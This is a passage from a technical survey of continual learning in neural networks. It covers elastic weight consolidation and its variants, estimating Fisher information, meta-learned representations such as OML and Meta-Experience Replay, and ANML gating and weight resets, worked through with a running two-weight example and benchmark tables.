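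This failure occurs mainly because the penalty does not constrain the output units for new digits, rather than because of the diagonal approximation. Suppose that after the first task, the network gives a picture of a 0 a score of 5 for "0" and 1 for "1". The second task contains only 2s and 3s, so training raises the scores for "2" and "3". It can raise them for every picture, since the data contains no 0s or 1s for which the higher scores would increase the loss. The penalty does not prevent this because the output units for "2" and "3" played no part in the first task, so their importance is zero. If the score for "2" rises to 8 on the old picture, the network classifies the 0 as a 2, even though its scores for "0" and "1" are still 5 and 1.

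Even a perfect record of the first task's loss would not prevent the network from confusing 0 with 2, because that loss only compared 0 with 1. The network needs a loss that compares 0 with 2, and replay provides one by training it on old pictures while all the outputs are in use. Telling the network which task a test picture comes from also removes the problem, because the network then compares only that task's two digits.

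### Adding up penalties over many tasks

The derivation above covers two tasks, A and B. For a third, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights close to both earlier solutions, with one penalty centred on A's solution and another on B's. Huszár objected that this counts A twice. The network found B's solution while the penalty was pulling it towards A's, so a penalty centred on B's solution already accounts for A.

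An example with one weight shows the size of the effect. The best weight is 0 for task A and 6 for tasks B and C, and each task's loss is half the squared distance from its best weight. Joint training on all three tasks gives the average, 4. Sequential training with λ = 1 gives 0 after A and 3 after B. On task C, separate penalties centred on 0 and 3 keep the weight at 3, because they count A three times as much as B. Huszár's version uses a single penalty centred on the latest solution, 3, with the importances of A and B added together. It gives 4, the same as joint training.

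Huszár's version also needs only one old value and one importance per weight, however many tasks there have been. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, built on it to make online EWC, which lets old importance fade:

running importance = γ × previous running importance + F for the latest task,

where γ is slightly less than 1. At γ = 0.95, a task learned 20 tasks ago counts for about 36% of its original importance. They also rescale each task's Fisher information so that no task gets more protection just because its numbers happen to be larger.

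"Progress & Compress" compared the methods on 50 Omniglot alphabets, learned one after another and visited up to five times each. The paper's full method, also called Progress & Compress, learns each alphabet in a second network without any penalty, then transfers the result to the main network, which online EWC protects.

| Method | Average accuracy after one visit (%) | After five visits (%) | Parameters |
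|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 26.2 | 60.7 | 217,000 |
| Learning without forgetting | 62.1 | 66.5 | 217,000 |
| EWC | 67.3 | 76.0 | 11.1 million |
| Online EWC | 70.0 | 79.2 | 446,000 |
| Progress & Compress | 70.3 | 82.8 | 659,000 |
| One network per alphabet | 88.3 | – | 5.7 million |

Online EWC did at least as well as EWC with about 4% of the parameters. The two retained the first alphabet about equally well, so double counting seems to matter less in practice than the arithmetic suggests. Huszár had expected that tuning λ could hide the effect. When Schwarz and colleagues trained a very small network on permuted MNIST without tuning, double counting did show up, and EWC remembered the first task better than online EWC. Separate penalties remain in use. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026), which trains networks to estimate the unknown quantities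 in statistical models, adds one EWC-style penalty per earlier task for cases where privacy or long task sequences make replay impractical.

A larger problem for both versions is that they reduce plasticity, the network's ability to learn new tasks. Schwarz and colleagues also measured how well a network learned a new Atari game after learning others, as a percentage of what a fresh network achieved. Plain training reached 117% after one earlier game and 98% after five, while EWC reached 55% and 54%. They blame accumulating penalties, but nearly all of the loss appeared after one earlier game, so accumulation can't be the main cause. But on a set of similar mazes, earlier learning helped even with online EWC, though less than with plain training.

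*Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* criticises the underlying use of each task's posterior as the prior for the next. This approach treats all tasks as equally relevant, however old they are, which can use up the network's capacity. It also counts repeated data as new evidence, which makes the posterior overconfident. The paper's method deliberately forgets some of the past, which is also the purpose of γ in online EWC.

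### How to compute the Fisher information

The original paper did not explain exactly how to compute F_i and has no official code. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares the main approaches researchers have used since.

The exact calculation of the Fisher goes through every old training example and every possible class, and weights each squared gradient by the probability the network gives that class. A faster version uses only 500 examples. Another samples one class per example from the network's predictions. The "empirical" Fisher uses only the correct class. Two popular software libraries sum the gradients over each batch before squaring them, which is probably the most common method in published work.

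These shortcuts can change the result considerably. If one example's gradient for a weight is +1 and another's is −1, the average of the squares is 1, but the square of the sum is 0. The empirical Fisher can also underestimate importance when the network fits its data well. After training on A, the two-weight network answers A perfectly, so the gradient for the correct answer is zero, both weights get an importance of zero, and EWC would protect neither. Real classifiers rarely fit their data exactly, but these gradients shrink as the fit improves. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) calls this problem gradient vanishing and proposes a different importance estimate to avoid it.

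Van de Ven tested the approaches with 30 runs each, always naming the task at test time. On Split MNIST, they all reached about 99% at their best λ, but the best λ for the batch method was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact one. Split CIFAR-10, which divides small photographs of ten kinds of object into five tasks, was harder:

| How F is computed | Average accuracy (%) | Total training time (seconds) |
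|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.9 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6 | 668 |
| One sampled class per example | 83.8 | 817 |
| Correct class only | 83.3 | 817 |
| Squared batch sums | 83.4 | 667 |
| No EWC | 69.5 | 627 |

He recommends the exact calculation, using fewer examples if time is short. The standard errors are about 0.7 points, so the 1.5-point lead over the batch method is much less certain than the lead of about 14 points that every version has over training without EWC. The difference in the best λ matters more for reading other papers, because anyone who copies λ from one paper but computes F differently may end up with a penalty that is far too weak or too strong.

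### Slowing weights down, and tests on language models

A recent alternative drops the penalty and slows down important weights directly. Aguilar, Zainal and Kavehei (2026), in *Metaplasticity as adaptive gradient preconditioning for incremental learning*, take the idea from metaplasticity, the way a synapse's history affects how easily it changes later. Their method, SynGAP, keeps a running average of the Fisher information and multiplies each weight's update by a factor that shrinks as its importance grows:

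factor = 1 − tanh(c × (F_i + small constant)) + ε.

As importance grows, tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the most important weights hardly move, while ε lets every weight change at least slightly. The method sets c from the average importance. If c is set to halve the updates of a weight of average importance, a weight three times as important moves at about 7% of normal speed. The method does not need labels marking where one task ends and another begins.

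On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, in the class-incremental setting, SynGAP reached 27.3%, compared with 17.6% for replay, 6.8% for a version of online EWC, 6.6% for plain gradient descent and 67.8% for joint training. The EWC result matches van de Ven and Tolias's finding that weight penalties barely help in this setting. But SynGAP also uses a small store of old examples, so comparing it with EWC doesn't isolate the effect of slowing weights down. Replay is the fairer comparison, and on a second benchmark, CORe50, SynGAP led it by only 1.4 points, less than the spread between runs. In the two-weight network, slowing weights down would delay the fall of w₁ during training on B, but unlike a penalty, it wouldn't stop the weights from ending at (0, 1) given enough steps and no stored examples.

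Importance penalties play a smaller part in work on language models, partly because of the resources they require. EWC stores an old value and an importance for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes per number, that adds 28 gigabytes to the 14 that the model itself takes up. *When to Review* (2026), which studies when to replay old text during further training of language models, tests EWC only on image and tabular data and describes such penalties as significantly more resource-intensive for language models. *Continual-learning for Modelling Low-Resource Languages from Large Language Models* (2026) trains adapters, small sets of added weights, for each language task to compare its own approach with EWC and learning without forgetting. A penalty on adapters alone needs much less memory because it covers far fewer weights.

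*Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) also uses EWC as a baseline for language models, with λ = 0.5. Given van de Ven's results, that value is hard to interpret without knowing how F was computed. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class EWC and its relatives as methods from a period when researchers assumed that a model learns before deployment, through gradient updates to its weights, from data collected in advance. They describe newer work on language models that drops one or more of those assumptions, for instance by training on text the model produces or by storing new knowledge outside the weights.

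## Making retention the outer objective

An outer objective can measure forgetting directly instead of estimating it from how far the weights have moved.

### The general form

Suppose one run of the inner loop takes k steps on new data and ends at weights θ_k. The outer objective is

J(ω) = average over many runs of [L_old(θ_k) + L_new(θ_k)],

where L_old and L_new are the losses on old and new tasks, both measured with the final weights. As before, ω is whatever the outer loop may change, such as the starting weights or the layers that turn inputs into features. The outer loop improves ω by gradient descent:

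new ω = ω − β × ∂J/∂ω.

∂J/∂ω is hard to compute because ω affects the loss only through the whole chain of inner steps. A single step of size α from starting weights θ₀ gives θ₁ = θ₀ − α × g_new(θ₀), where g_new is the gradient of the new loss. This step multiplies a small change in θ₀ by 1 − α × (second derivative of the new loss). The derivative over k steps is the product of k such factors, and the computer must keep a record of every step to work backwards through them.

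Son, Lee and Kim (2023) call this setting meta-continual learning in *When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning*. The data is divided into episodes, each with a stream of examples in which tasks arrive one after another and a test set that covers all of those tasks. Meta-training uses many episodes, and meta-testing uses new ones, usually with different tasks.

### What one step does to an old task

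A short calculation shows when learning B harms A. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at the current weights θ. One step on B moves the weights to θ − α × g_B, and for a small step

L_A(θ − α × g_B) ≈ L_A(θ) − α × (g_A · g_B).

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step on B also lowers the loss on A, which researchers call transfer. If it is negative, the step raises the loss on A, which they call interference.

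In the two-weight network, the gradient for an example is the error times the input, so

g_A · g_B = (error on A) × (error on B) × (x_A · x_B).

The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a dot product of 1. After one step on B at a step size of 0.1, the weights are (0.9, 1), the error on A is −0.1 and the error on B is 0.9. The gradients' dot product is −0.09, so the formula predicts that the next step will raise A's loss by 0.009. The actual rise is 0.013, because the formula is an approximation that leaves out a term that grows with the square of the step size.

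That omitted term matters most when the network has just finished learning A. At (1, 1) the error on A is zero, so the dot product is zero, yet the first step on B still raises A's loss from 0 to 0.005. A dot product of zero at the start of a step therefore doesn't guarantee that the step won't raise A's loss.

In this example, better features do guarantee that training on B won't harm performance on A. Suppose the network first converts each input (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − x₂, x₂) and applies its two weights to the result. Task A's input becomes (0, 1) and task B's becomes (1, 0). The dot product of these inputs is zero, so the dot product of the gradients is too, whatever the errors are. A's answer now depends only on w₂, and training on B changes only w₁, so A's answer stays the same however long the network trains on B. On the graph of possible weights, A's solutions now form the line w₂ = 2,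 which meets B's line at a right angle, so training on B moves the weights along A's line.

Complete separation isn't always desirable, though. Suppose a third task asks for 4 on the original input (2, 2). Any weights that solve A also solve this task, because the two tasks share the same features. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) point out that using entirely separate weights for two examples stops them from helping each other as well as from harming each other. They argue that a learner should learn from experience when to share weights.

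### Rewarding gradients that agree

Riemer and colleagues turned the dot product into a training method called Meta-Experience Replay. For two examples i and j, the quantity they want to minimise is

L_i + L_j − α × (g_i · g_j).

Between two sets of weights with equal losses, this favours the one at which the gradients agree. Differentiating the dot product directly would require second derivatives, so the method uses a cheaper procedure called Reptile, from Nichol and Schulman (2018). Reptile takes several ordinary steps in a row and then moves the weights only part of the way from their starting point to where those steps ended:

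new θ = θ_start + β × (θ_end − θ_start).

The reward for agreement comes from taking the steps in a row. After a step on example 1, the gradient for example 2 is no longer g₂ but approximately g₂ − α × H₂g₁, where H₂ is the matrix of second derivatives of L₂. If the order of the examples is random, H₂g₁ is on average half the gradient of g₁ · g₂. Together, the two steps therefore lower

L₁ + L₂ − (α/2) × (g₁ · g₂).

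Ordinary gradient descent on shuffled examples has the same hidden term. The partial move allows this term to be stronger, because a large α gives agreement more weight while a small β keeps the overall movement small. Longer runs also strengthen it, because a run of s steps has s losses but s(s − 1)/2 pairs. The method therefore takes one example per step instead of averaging over a batch.

The derivation needs examples in random order, which a continual learner doesn't get. Riemer and colleagues supply it by replay. They keep a store in which every example seen so far has an equal chance of a place, and mix random draws from it with the current example. They tested the method on 20 tasks of rotated or pixel-shuffled digits, with 1,000 training examples per task, and compared it with plain replay and with gradient episodic memory. Final accuracies in per cent were:

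| Method | Rotated, 5,120 stored | Rotated, 200 stored | Shuffled, 5,120 stored | Shuffled, 200 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient episodic memory | 87.6 | 67.4 | 83.0 | 55.4 |
| Plain replay | 87.8 | 70.7 | 84.3 | 69.5 |
| Meta-Experience Replay, one batch per new example | 88.9 | 73.7 | 84.7 | 70.3 |
| Meta-Experience Replay, five or ten batches | 89.6 | 77.4 | 85.5 | 73.5 |

EWC, which stores no examples, reached 58.0% on the rotated digits and 62.3% on the shuffled ones. Replay alone accounts for most of the gap between EWC and the best method. The version with five or ten batches also trains more on each new example, so the one-batch version better shows what rewarding agreement adds. That version beat plain replay by 0.4 to 3 points.

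The method changed the gradients as intended. With plain replay, the dot product between the gradients for new and old examples averaged −1.65 on the rotated digits and −0.57 on the shuffled ones. With the one-batch version of Meta-Experience Replay, the averages were +0.02 and +0.04. Smaller gradients alone could bring a negative average closer to zero but could not make it positive.

Meta-Experience Replay's most striking score came on Omniglot, with each of the 50 alphabets as a task. It reached 75.2%, compared with 18.0% for gradient episodic memory and 4.6% for EWC. However, the best setting found for β was 1, which turns the partial move into a full one and reduces the method to replay with one example per step. Gradient episodic memory also did poorly on this benchmark because it stored only recent examples and its calculation failed at many settings. The Omniglot result is therefore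 strong evidence for careful replay but provides little evidence about the partial move.

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to models with 99 million to 6 billion weights. The researchers trained each model on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, then the same amount of French and of German. Replayed older text made up 0, 25 or 50% of each batch, and every 500 batches they applied Reptile's partial move, which adds almost no overhead. At every model size, forgetting was lowest with 50% replay and the partial move together. When they extended the sequence to five languages, forgetting was still severe with the partial move but no replay.

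On three tests of knowledge and common sense, the model with 560 million weights averaged 66.4 with 25% replay and 67.5 with the partial move added, about the same as joint training. The model with 1 billion weights gained little on average. The researchers credit aligned gradients for the improvements, but the partial move is also the core of Lookahead, an optimiser for ordinary training, so steadier training could explain some of the improvements. Replay at 25% raises the computation per new token by a third, and replay at 50% doubles it.

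Meta-Experience Replay adjusts the weights as the data stream arrives, without a separate meta-training phase, and relies on agreement between gradients to predict retention. *Learning to Continually Learn with the Bayesian Principle* (Lee, Jeon et al., 2024) warns against confusing such work with meta-continual learning, which has different assumptions and a different objective.

### Learning features that resist interference

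Javed and White (2019), in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*, put the loss after sequential learning directly into the outer objective. They call their method OML, for online-aware meta-learning. It divides a network into an encoder, the early layers that turn an input into features, and a head, the last layers that turn features into an answer. Only the head learns in the inner loop. Meta-training repeats four steps:

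1. Draw a continual learning problem, for example a sequence of new characters to recognise.
2. Go through its examples in order, one example per step, and update the head by plain gradient descent. The encoder stays fixed.
3. Measure the loss of the resulting network on examples from the whole problem, including the parts it learned first.
4. Work backwards through all of the head's updates to find how the encoder affected that loss, and change the encoder to reduce it.

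The outer loop also learns the head's starting weights. At meta-testing, the encoder is permanently frozen, and the head learns new tasks by plain gradient descent, with no replay or penalty.

The two-weight network illustrates how the outer loop can find the features described earlier. The encoder converts (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − c × x₂, x₂), where c is a number the outer loop can change. The head starts at (0, 0) and trains fully on A, then fully on B.

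| c | Features of A | Features of B | Answer to A after training on B (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | (1, 0) | 1.6 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 |

The answer to B is 0 in every row, which is correct. The loss on A falls steadily as c rises from 0 to 1, so gradient descent in the outer loop leads to the features that separate the tasks.

Joint training on A and B would not require changing c. At any value of c, some pair of head weights solves both tasks, so the joint loss can reach zero without better features. Ordinary pretraining has the same limitation, since it favours features that make the answers easy to find when all the data is available together. The difference between c = 0 and c = 1 appears only when the head learns the tasks one after the other.

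The most computationally demanding part of OML is working backwards through the updates. In one of Javed and White's experiments, a problem has 1,000 examples and therefore 1,000 updates. They cut this chain into pieces of five steps. After each piece, they measure the loss on the examples so far, calculate how the encoder affected it through those five updates alone, and add the result to a running total. They change the encoder once, at the end of the stream. The head is not reset between pieces, so its latest updates can still damage old knowledge, and the outer loop can correct for that. But the calculation misses any effect that takes more than five steps to appear.

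*Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling* (2023) calls this shortened version a suboptimal objective and keeps the full chain when it uses OML for comparison. Training with the shortcut takes little compute. Javed and White needed about an hour on a single GPU to learn good Omniglot features, and less than five hours even for a problem in which they backpropagated through all 400 steps.

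### Sine waves and handwritten characters

That 400-step problem was to learn ten sine waves one after another, with 40 steps on each, and then reproduce all ten. The waves differed in height and horizontal shift, and the input included a label for the wave. Javed and White meta-trained on 400 waves and tested on 500 others. With OML features, the average error barely rose as the network learned more waves. With features from ordinary pretraining, the network was accurate on the tenth wave but had large errors on the early ones.

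In a harder test, on Omniglot, Javed and White meta-trained the network on 963 characters and tested it on sequences of up to 200 characters drawn from the other 660. The network learned the characters one at a time, from a few images each, and had to choose among all those it had seen so far, so this was class-incremental learning. It remained almost perfectly accurate throughout on the images it had trained on. Accuracy was lower on new images of the same characters, which Javed and White attribute mainly to the small number of training images.

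To test whether training on ordered examples was responsible, they meta-trained another encoder for fast learning alone. Its inner loop used all the training examples at every step, so later examples could not overwrite earlier ones. The two encoders did equally well at learning new characters from five passes over shuffled data, but OML did clearly better when the characters arrived in order. This is good evidence for the outer objective, because the encoders were equally useful for recognising characters but differed in how well their features survived sequential learning.

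They also combined OML features with existing methods. The table below gives test accuracy in per cent after the network learned 50 characters one at a time, where guessing would score 2%. The "standard" networks had first trained on the 963 meta-training characters in the usual way, and they kept updating all their weights. The other two columns use a frozen encoder. Replay methods could store 200 examples.

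| How the network learns | Standard network | Pretrained features | OML features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain updates | 4.6 | 21.2 | 64.7 |
| EWC | 5.1 | 18.7 | 64.4 |
| Replay | 52.6 | 36.7 | 68.2 |
| Meta-Experience Replay | 54.9 | 62.8 | 76.0 |
| Plain updates, shuffled data | 54.0 | 54.3 | 75.1 |

Changing the features made far more difference than adding EWC, which stayed within a few points of plain updates in every column. Freezing the encoder can't fully explain the gain, because the pretrained encoder was frozen too and reached only 21.2%. With OML features, plain updates did better than any method in the other two columns, including methods that stored old examples. The pattern held when the network learned 100 characters in 20 groups of five. Plain updates scored 1.4% on a standard network, 11.8% on pretrained features and 55.3% on OML features.

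The last row helps separate forgetting from slow learning. Learning the characters in order instead of shuffled lowered the standard network's score by 49 points, the pretrained features' by 33 and the OML features' by 10, so OML greatly reduced the damage from ordered data. But OML features also led pretrained features by 21 points on shuffled data, where forgetting was hardly an issue. About half of OML's 44-point lead over ordinary pretraining on ordered data therefore comes from faster learning rather than better retention. The whole lead is still a success for the outer objective, which includes both learning speed and retention.

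The published scores also somewhat understate OML's performance. According to Irie and colleagues, Javed and White later fixed a serious bug in their public code, after which OML matched ANML, a successor that adds learned gates. OML remains a common reference point, and *MetaCLBench* (2025), a benchmark for small devices, includes it and several variants.

OML has a more serious limitation when the new tasks differ from the meta-training tasks. Irie and colleagues took the published OML network, meta-trained on Omniglot, and tested it on the MNIST digits in five class-incremental tasks. In one version of the test, they changed only the step size. The network did poorly, which surprised them because moving from Omniglot to MNIST is usually easy when a network only has to learn a few new classes at once. In the main Omniglot experiments, the new characters came from the same collection as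 the old ones, so those results show that OML can learn to retain more of a familiar kind of task, but they don't show that it resists forgetting in general.

### Sparse features that nobody asked for

The features of A and B in the two-weight example, (0, 1) and (1, 0), are sparse, which means that each input activates only a few of the units. French's 1991 method was designed to produce such features by strengthening the most active units. OML has no such rule, yet it produced the sparsest features of any method Javed and White tried.

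| Encoder | Units active for an average input (%) | Units never active (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OML | 3.8 | 0 |
| Trained for sparsity, best accuracy | 15 | 0.7 |
| Trained for sparsity, as sparse as OML | 4.9 | 14 |
| Ordinary pretraining | 38 | 3 |

The encoder had 2,304 output units, so an average character activated about 88 of them under OML and about 875 under ordinary pretraining. The network trained explicitly for sparsity could come close to OML's figure only by leaving 14% of its units permanently unused, whereas OML's encoder used every unit for some input. A network can satisfy a penalty on activity by switching units off, which wastes capacity without making different inputs activate different units.

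Sparse features help because a head weight changes only if the unit that feeds it is active. If two characters each activated a random 3.8% of the units, they would share about three of the 88 units each activates, so learning one would not change most of the weights the other uses. Sparsity also eases the problem that makes weight penalties fail in class-incremental learning, because training can raise a new class's score on its own pictures while barely affecting that score on pictures from old classes.

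This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove that sparsity caused the better retention. The network trained for sparsity did worse even on shuffled data, so its features were poorer for reasons unrelated to forgetting. No experiment forced OML to use denser features to see whether forgetting returned. The comparison does support Javed and White's objection to using sparsity as a target, which is that sparsity is a proxy and a network can achieve it without better retention.

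### Is a good starting point enough?

OML freezes the encoder after meta-training. Javed and White also tried a simpler design, in which the outer loop chooses only the starting weights and all of them can change afterward. It did much worse, was more sensitive to settings, and took longer to meta-train. They attribute this to gradient descent changing the early layers to suit whatever examples are arriving, which disturbs the features that old answers depend on. When they let all the weights change during meta-training but froze the early layers at meta-testing, the model did not do too badly, which fits their explanation.

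Spigler (2019), in *Meta-learnt priors slow down catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, reached a more favourable conclusion about learned starting points. His outer objective is

average over tasks i of [L_i(θ_n) + L_i(θ_i)],

where θ_i are the weights right after learning task i and θ_n are the weights after the last task. In terms of the accuracy matrix, it rewards both the diagonal and the last row. To save computation, he ignored how the inner steps depend on the starting weights, and applied the gradients measured at the later weights directly to the starting ones.

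He tested the result on 100 Omniglot tasks in a row. Each task was to tell five characters apart, and all tasks shared the same five outputs. He then fitted a curve to the decline in accuracy on each task:

accuracy after t more tasks = a × e^(−t/τ) + 20%,

where 20% is the score from guessing and a larger τ means slower forgetting. When he meta-trained on single tasks, as in ordinary meta-learning, τ was 5.8. It rose to 13.4 with sequences of five tasks, 15.9 with ten, 27.8 with twenty and 48.8 with fifty. After ten further tasks, a network with τ = 5.8 keeps about 18% of its advantage over guessing, whereas one with τ = 48.8 keeps about 81%. After a hundred further tasks, even the better network keeps only about 13%.

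When Spigler removed performance right after learning from the outer objective and optimised only final accuracy, using sequences of ten tasks, the network did poorly after the first few tasks and depended on later tasks to improve its performance on the earlier ones.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Spigler showed that a starting point learned by training on sequences slows forgetting compared with a random one or one from ordinary meta-learning, but he did not compare it with a frozen encoder. Javed and White did, and found the encoder better. Both results can hold if a learned starting point helps but still lets later training change the features.

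The two-weight network gives a further reason to prefer learned features. With the original inputs, the starting point (−1, 1) prevents forgetting only because B's target is 0. If the target were 3, training on B would move the weights from (0, 2) to (3, 2) and A's answer would rise from 2 to 5. With A represented as (0, 1) and B as (1, 0), training on B leaves A's answer unchanged whatever B's target is. So a good starting point depends on the answers, whereas features only need to give the inputs representations that don't overlap. This matters in a test on new characters with arbitrary labels, because the answers aren't available to the outer loop in advance.

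How much the choice of outer objective matters also depends on the test. In another of Spigler's experiments, which used small photographs of objects, each task had its own output layer and the network was told which one to use. Ordinary meta-learning gave τ = 91.5, and meta-training on sequences of twenty tasks raised it to 273.8. When tasks don't compete for the same outputs, reusable features prevent much of the forgetting even if they weren't trained for retention.

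### Freezing the network completely

The head in OML still learns by gradient descent, so it can still forget. Lee and colleagues go further and freeze the entire neural network after meta-training. During the inner loop, a simple statistical model does all the learning. The network converts each example into an estimate z and a precision P, which expresses how much weight the estimate deserves. The statistical model then updates a running average m and its total precision Λ:

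new Λ = Λ + P, and new m = (Λ × m + P × z) / (new Λ).

If m starts at 0 with a precision of 1, and estimates of 6 and 3 arrive with a precision of 1 each, the average goes from 0 to 3 and stays at 3. In the opposite order, it goes to 1.5 and then to 3. The order doesn't affect the result, so the statistical model forgets nothing. To recognise images, it can keep a separate average for every class, and learning a new class leaves the other averages unchanged. Unlike EWC, this update applies Bayes' rule exactly.

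The outer objective is still the loss on all tasks after the whole stream. Since the result doesn't depend on the order of the examples, meta-training can process them in parallel. It also avoids the second derivatives that OML requires. Lee and colleagues report significantly better performance than earlier methods with less computation.

Because the network is frozen, it can't learn new features when new tasks arrive. If it gives two new classes the same features, averaging won't separate them, and a frozen OML encoder has the same weakness. Javed and White suggest retraining the encoder from time to time on a store of recent data, and report promising first experiments. This would let the features keep improving, but it would also bring back stored examples, which the frozen encoder had made less necessary.

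## Learned gating, and how much a simple reset explains

After meta-training, OML protects old knowledge by keeping its features fixed. ANML (A Neuromodulated Meta-Learning Algorithm) adds a second network that switches off a different set of the main network's features for each input. In *Learning to Continually Learn*, Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020) used ANML to learn 600 classes in a row with little forgetting. Three members of that team later found that the second network was unnecessary. Much of the benefit came from a small step in the training procedure that repeatedly resets some of the weights to random values.

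### How the gates work

ANML's main network, called the prediction network, has three convolutional layers, which detect patterns in the image, and a last layer that turns the resulting features into a score for each class. The second network, called the neuromodulatory network, receives the same image and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. These numbers act as gates:

score for a class = Σ wᵢ × mᵢ × hᵢ,

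where hᵢ is feature i, mᵢ is its gate, and wᵢ is the weight connecting the feature to that class. A gate of 1 leaves the feature unchanged and a gate of 0 removes it.

The gates also control learning. The gradient for wᵢ is the error in the score times mᵢ × hᵢ, and the gradient that flows back to the layers computing hᵢ is the error times wᵢ × mᵢ. A closed gate therefore keeps a feature out of the answer and also stops the current example from changing the weights on either side of it. For examples A and B, the dot product of the gradients for one class's last-layer weights is

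(error on A) × (error on B) × Σ mᵢ(A)hᵢ(A) × mᵢ(B)hᵢ(B).

A feature adds nothing to this sum if its gate is closed for either example.

In the two-weight network, suppose the gate on the first input is 1 − x₂ and the gate on the second is always 1. Task A's input (1, 1) becomes (0, 1), while B's input (1, 0) stays the same. These are the features that kept the tasks apart under OML, so training on B leaves A's answer at 2.

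Beaulieu and colleagues argue that blocking activity is necessary as well as blocking updates. In their example, an agent has separate networks for chess and cycling. Practising one skill can't damage the other, but the agent will do both badly if both networks send commands to its muscles at once.

Masse, Grant and Freedman had already used gates to reduce forgetting in 2018, on sequences of up to 500 classes. They chose the gates at random for each task and supplied the network with the task's identity. ANML learns its gates and computes them from the image alone.

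### Training on one class, testing on 600

Working backwards through a full sequence of 600 classes would take too much memory and make the gradients unstable, so each meta-training step in ANML covers one Omniglot character:

1. Copy the prediction network. In the copy, reset the last-layer weights that lead to this character's output to random values.
2. Train the copy on 20 images of the character, with one gradient step per image. The neuromodulatory network stays fixed.
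3. Measure the copy's loss on those 20 images plus 64 images drawn at random from all 963 meta-training characters.
4. Work backwards through the 20 updates, and change the neuromodulatory network and the prediction network's starting weights to reduce that loss.

Beaulieu and colleagues repeated this 20,000 times. The starting weights carry over from one step to the next, so the network gradually learns to recognise the meta-training characters. The 64 random images show how much of that knowledge the latest 20 updates damaged. The outer objective includes both new learning and retention, as in OML, but it measures the damage from only one new class at a time.

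Without the reset in step 1, the starting weights would already recognise the character before the inner loop began, whereas every character is new at meta-testing.

The meta-test used 600 new characters. The network trained on 15 images of each, one character after another, with one update per image and 9,000 updates in all. These updates changed only the last layer. The network then classified five unseen images of each character, choosing among all 600, so guessing would score about 0.2%. By then it had made 8,985 updates since last training on the first character.

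### How much the number of trained layers mattered

The researchers also trained each network on the same images in shuffled order, which gives a ceiling for what it could achieve without forgetting.

| Method | Layers that learn at meta-testing | Accuracy, characters in order (%) | Accuracy, shuffled images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANML | Last | 63.8 | 71 |
| OML, last layer only | Last | 44.2 | about 61 |
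| OML | Last two | 18.2 | about 61 |

The two OML figures for shuffled images are derived from the relative drops of 27% and 70% that Beaulieu and colleagues report. ANML's relative drop was 10%. A new network without meta-training needed 20 passes over shuffled images to reach 61.8%. ANML slightly exceeded that after one pass over images in order.

Training only OML's last layer recovers 26 points of ANML's 46-point lead over standard OML, so the full lead greatly overstates what the gates contribute. Both versions of OML do about equally well on shuffled images, which means that training the extra layer increased forgetting without making the network a poorer learner overall. Training one layer worked better for OML on sequences of 300 or more characters, but training two worked better with up to 150.

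The remaining gap between ANML and one-layer OML is about 20 points. ANML also leads by about 10 points on shuffled images, so roughly half of the 20-point gap comes from better learning rather than better retention. ANML's last layer also has about 2 million weights and OML's has about 1 million, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched.

Letting more of the network learn at meta-testing hurt both methods. ANML fell to 31.5% when the whole prediction network could change, and OML fell below 1% when even one of its convolutional layers could.

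### What the gates select

Gating reduced the share of features feeding ANML's last layer that an average image activated from 52.8% to 5.9%. Every feature was active for at least one class, so no units were wasted. OML's features were even sparser, at 3.9% active, yet OML forgot more, so sparsity alone can't explain ANML's results.

On average, about 57% of the gates were open. If they had opened independently of the features, around 30% of the features would have stayed active. The actual share was much lower, which suggests that the gates mostly close, or nearly close, on features that would otherwise be active.

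The gates also contain much information about which character an image shows. Beaulieu and colleagues classified images of new characters by finding the five most similar training images and using their labels. Comparing only the gate values gave 70.9% accuracy, versus 24.3% when the neuromodulatory network had random weights. Comparing the prediction network's features gave 57% accuracy before gating and 81.1% after.

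The researchers took this as support for their hypothesis that ANML stores different kinds of images in different parts of the network. But the neuromodulatory network may simply be a second feature extractor that makes the characters easier to tell apart. Measuring the gates in a trained network can't show whether they are necessary, because a network trained without them might learn equally good features.

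### Removing the gates and the outer loop

Frati, Traft and colleagues (2023), in *Reset It and Forget It*, trained the prediction network without gates and switched the other parts of the procedure on and off. They compared three ways of preparing the network for new classes:

- Ordinary pretraining uses shuffled batches of images from all the meta-training classes.
- Alternating training takes a series of single-image steps on one class, then one step on a batch that mixes that class with random images from all classes. It continues from the weights it has reached.
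- Meta-learning uses the same images in the same order, but works backwards through the single-image steps and applies the result to the starting weights.

Let θ₀ be the weights before the single-image steps, θ_k the weights after them, and L the loss on the mixed batch. The last two methods differ only in their final update:

alternating: new θ = θ_k − β × (gradient of L with respect to θ_k)

meta-learning: new θ = θ₀ − β × (gradient of L with respect to θ₀).

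The researchers ran each method with and without resets. In alternating training and meta-learning, they reset the last-layer weights for each class just before its turn. In ordinary pretraining, resetting the whole last layer at the start of every pass through the data usually worked best. Accuracies on the 600-character test, in per cent, were:

| Preparation | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
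| Ordinary pretraining | 42.0 | 56.4 |
| Alternating training | 42.6 | 57.0 |
| Meta-learning, no gates | 42.2 | 67.6 |
| Meta-learning with gates (ANML) | 41.5 | 67.0 |

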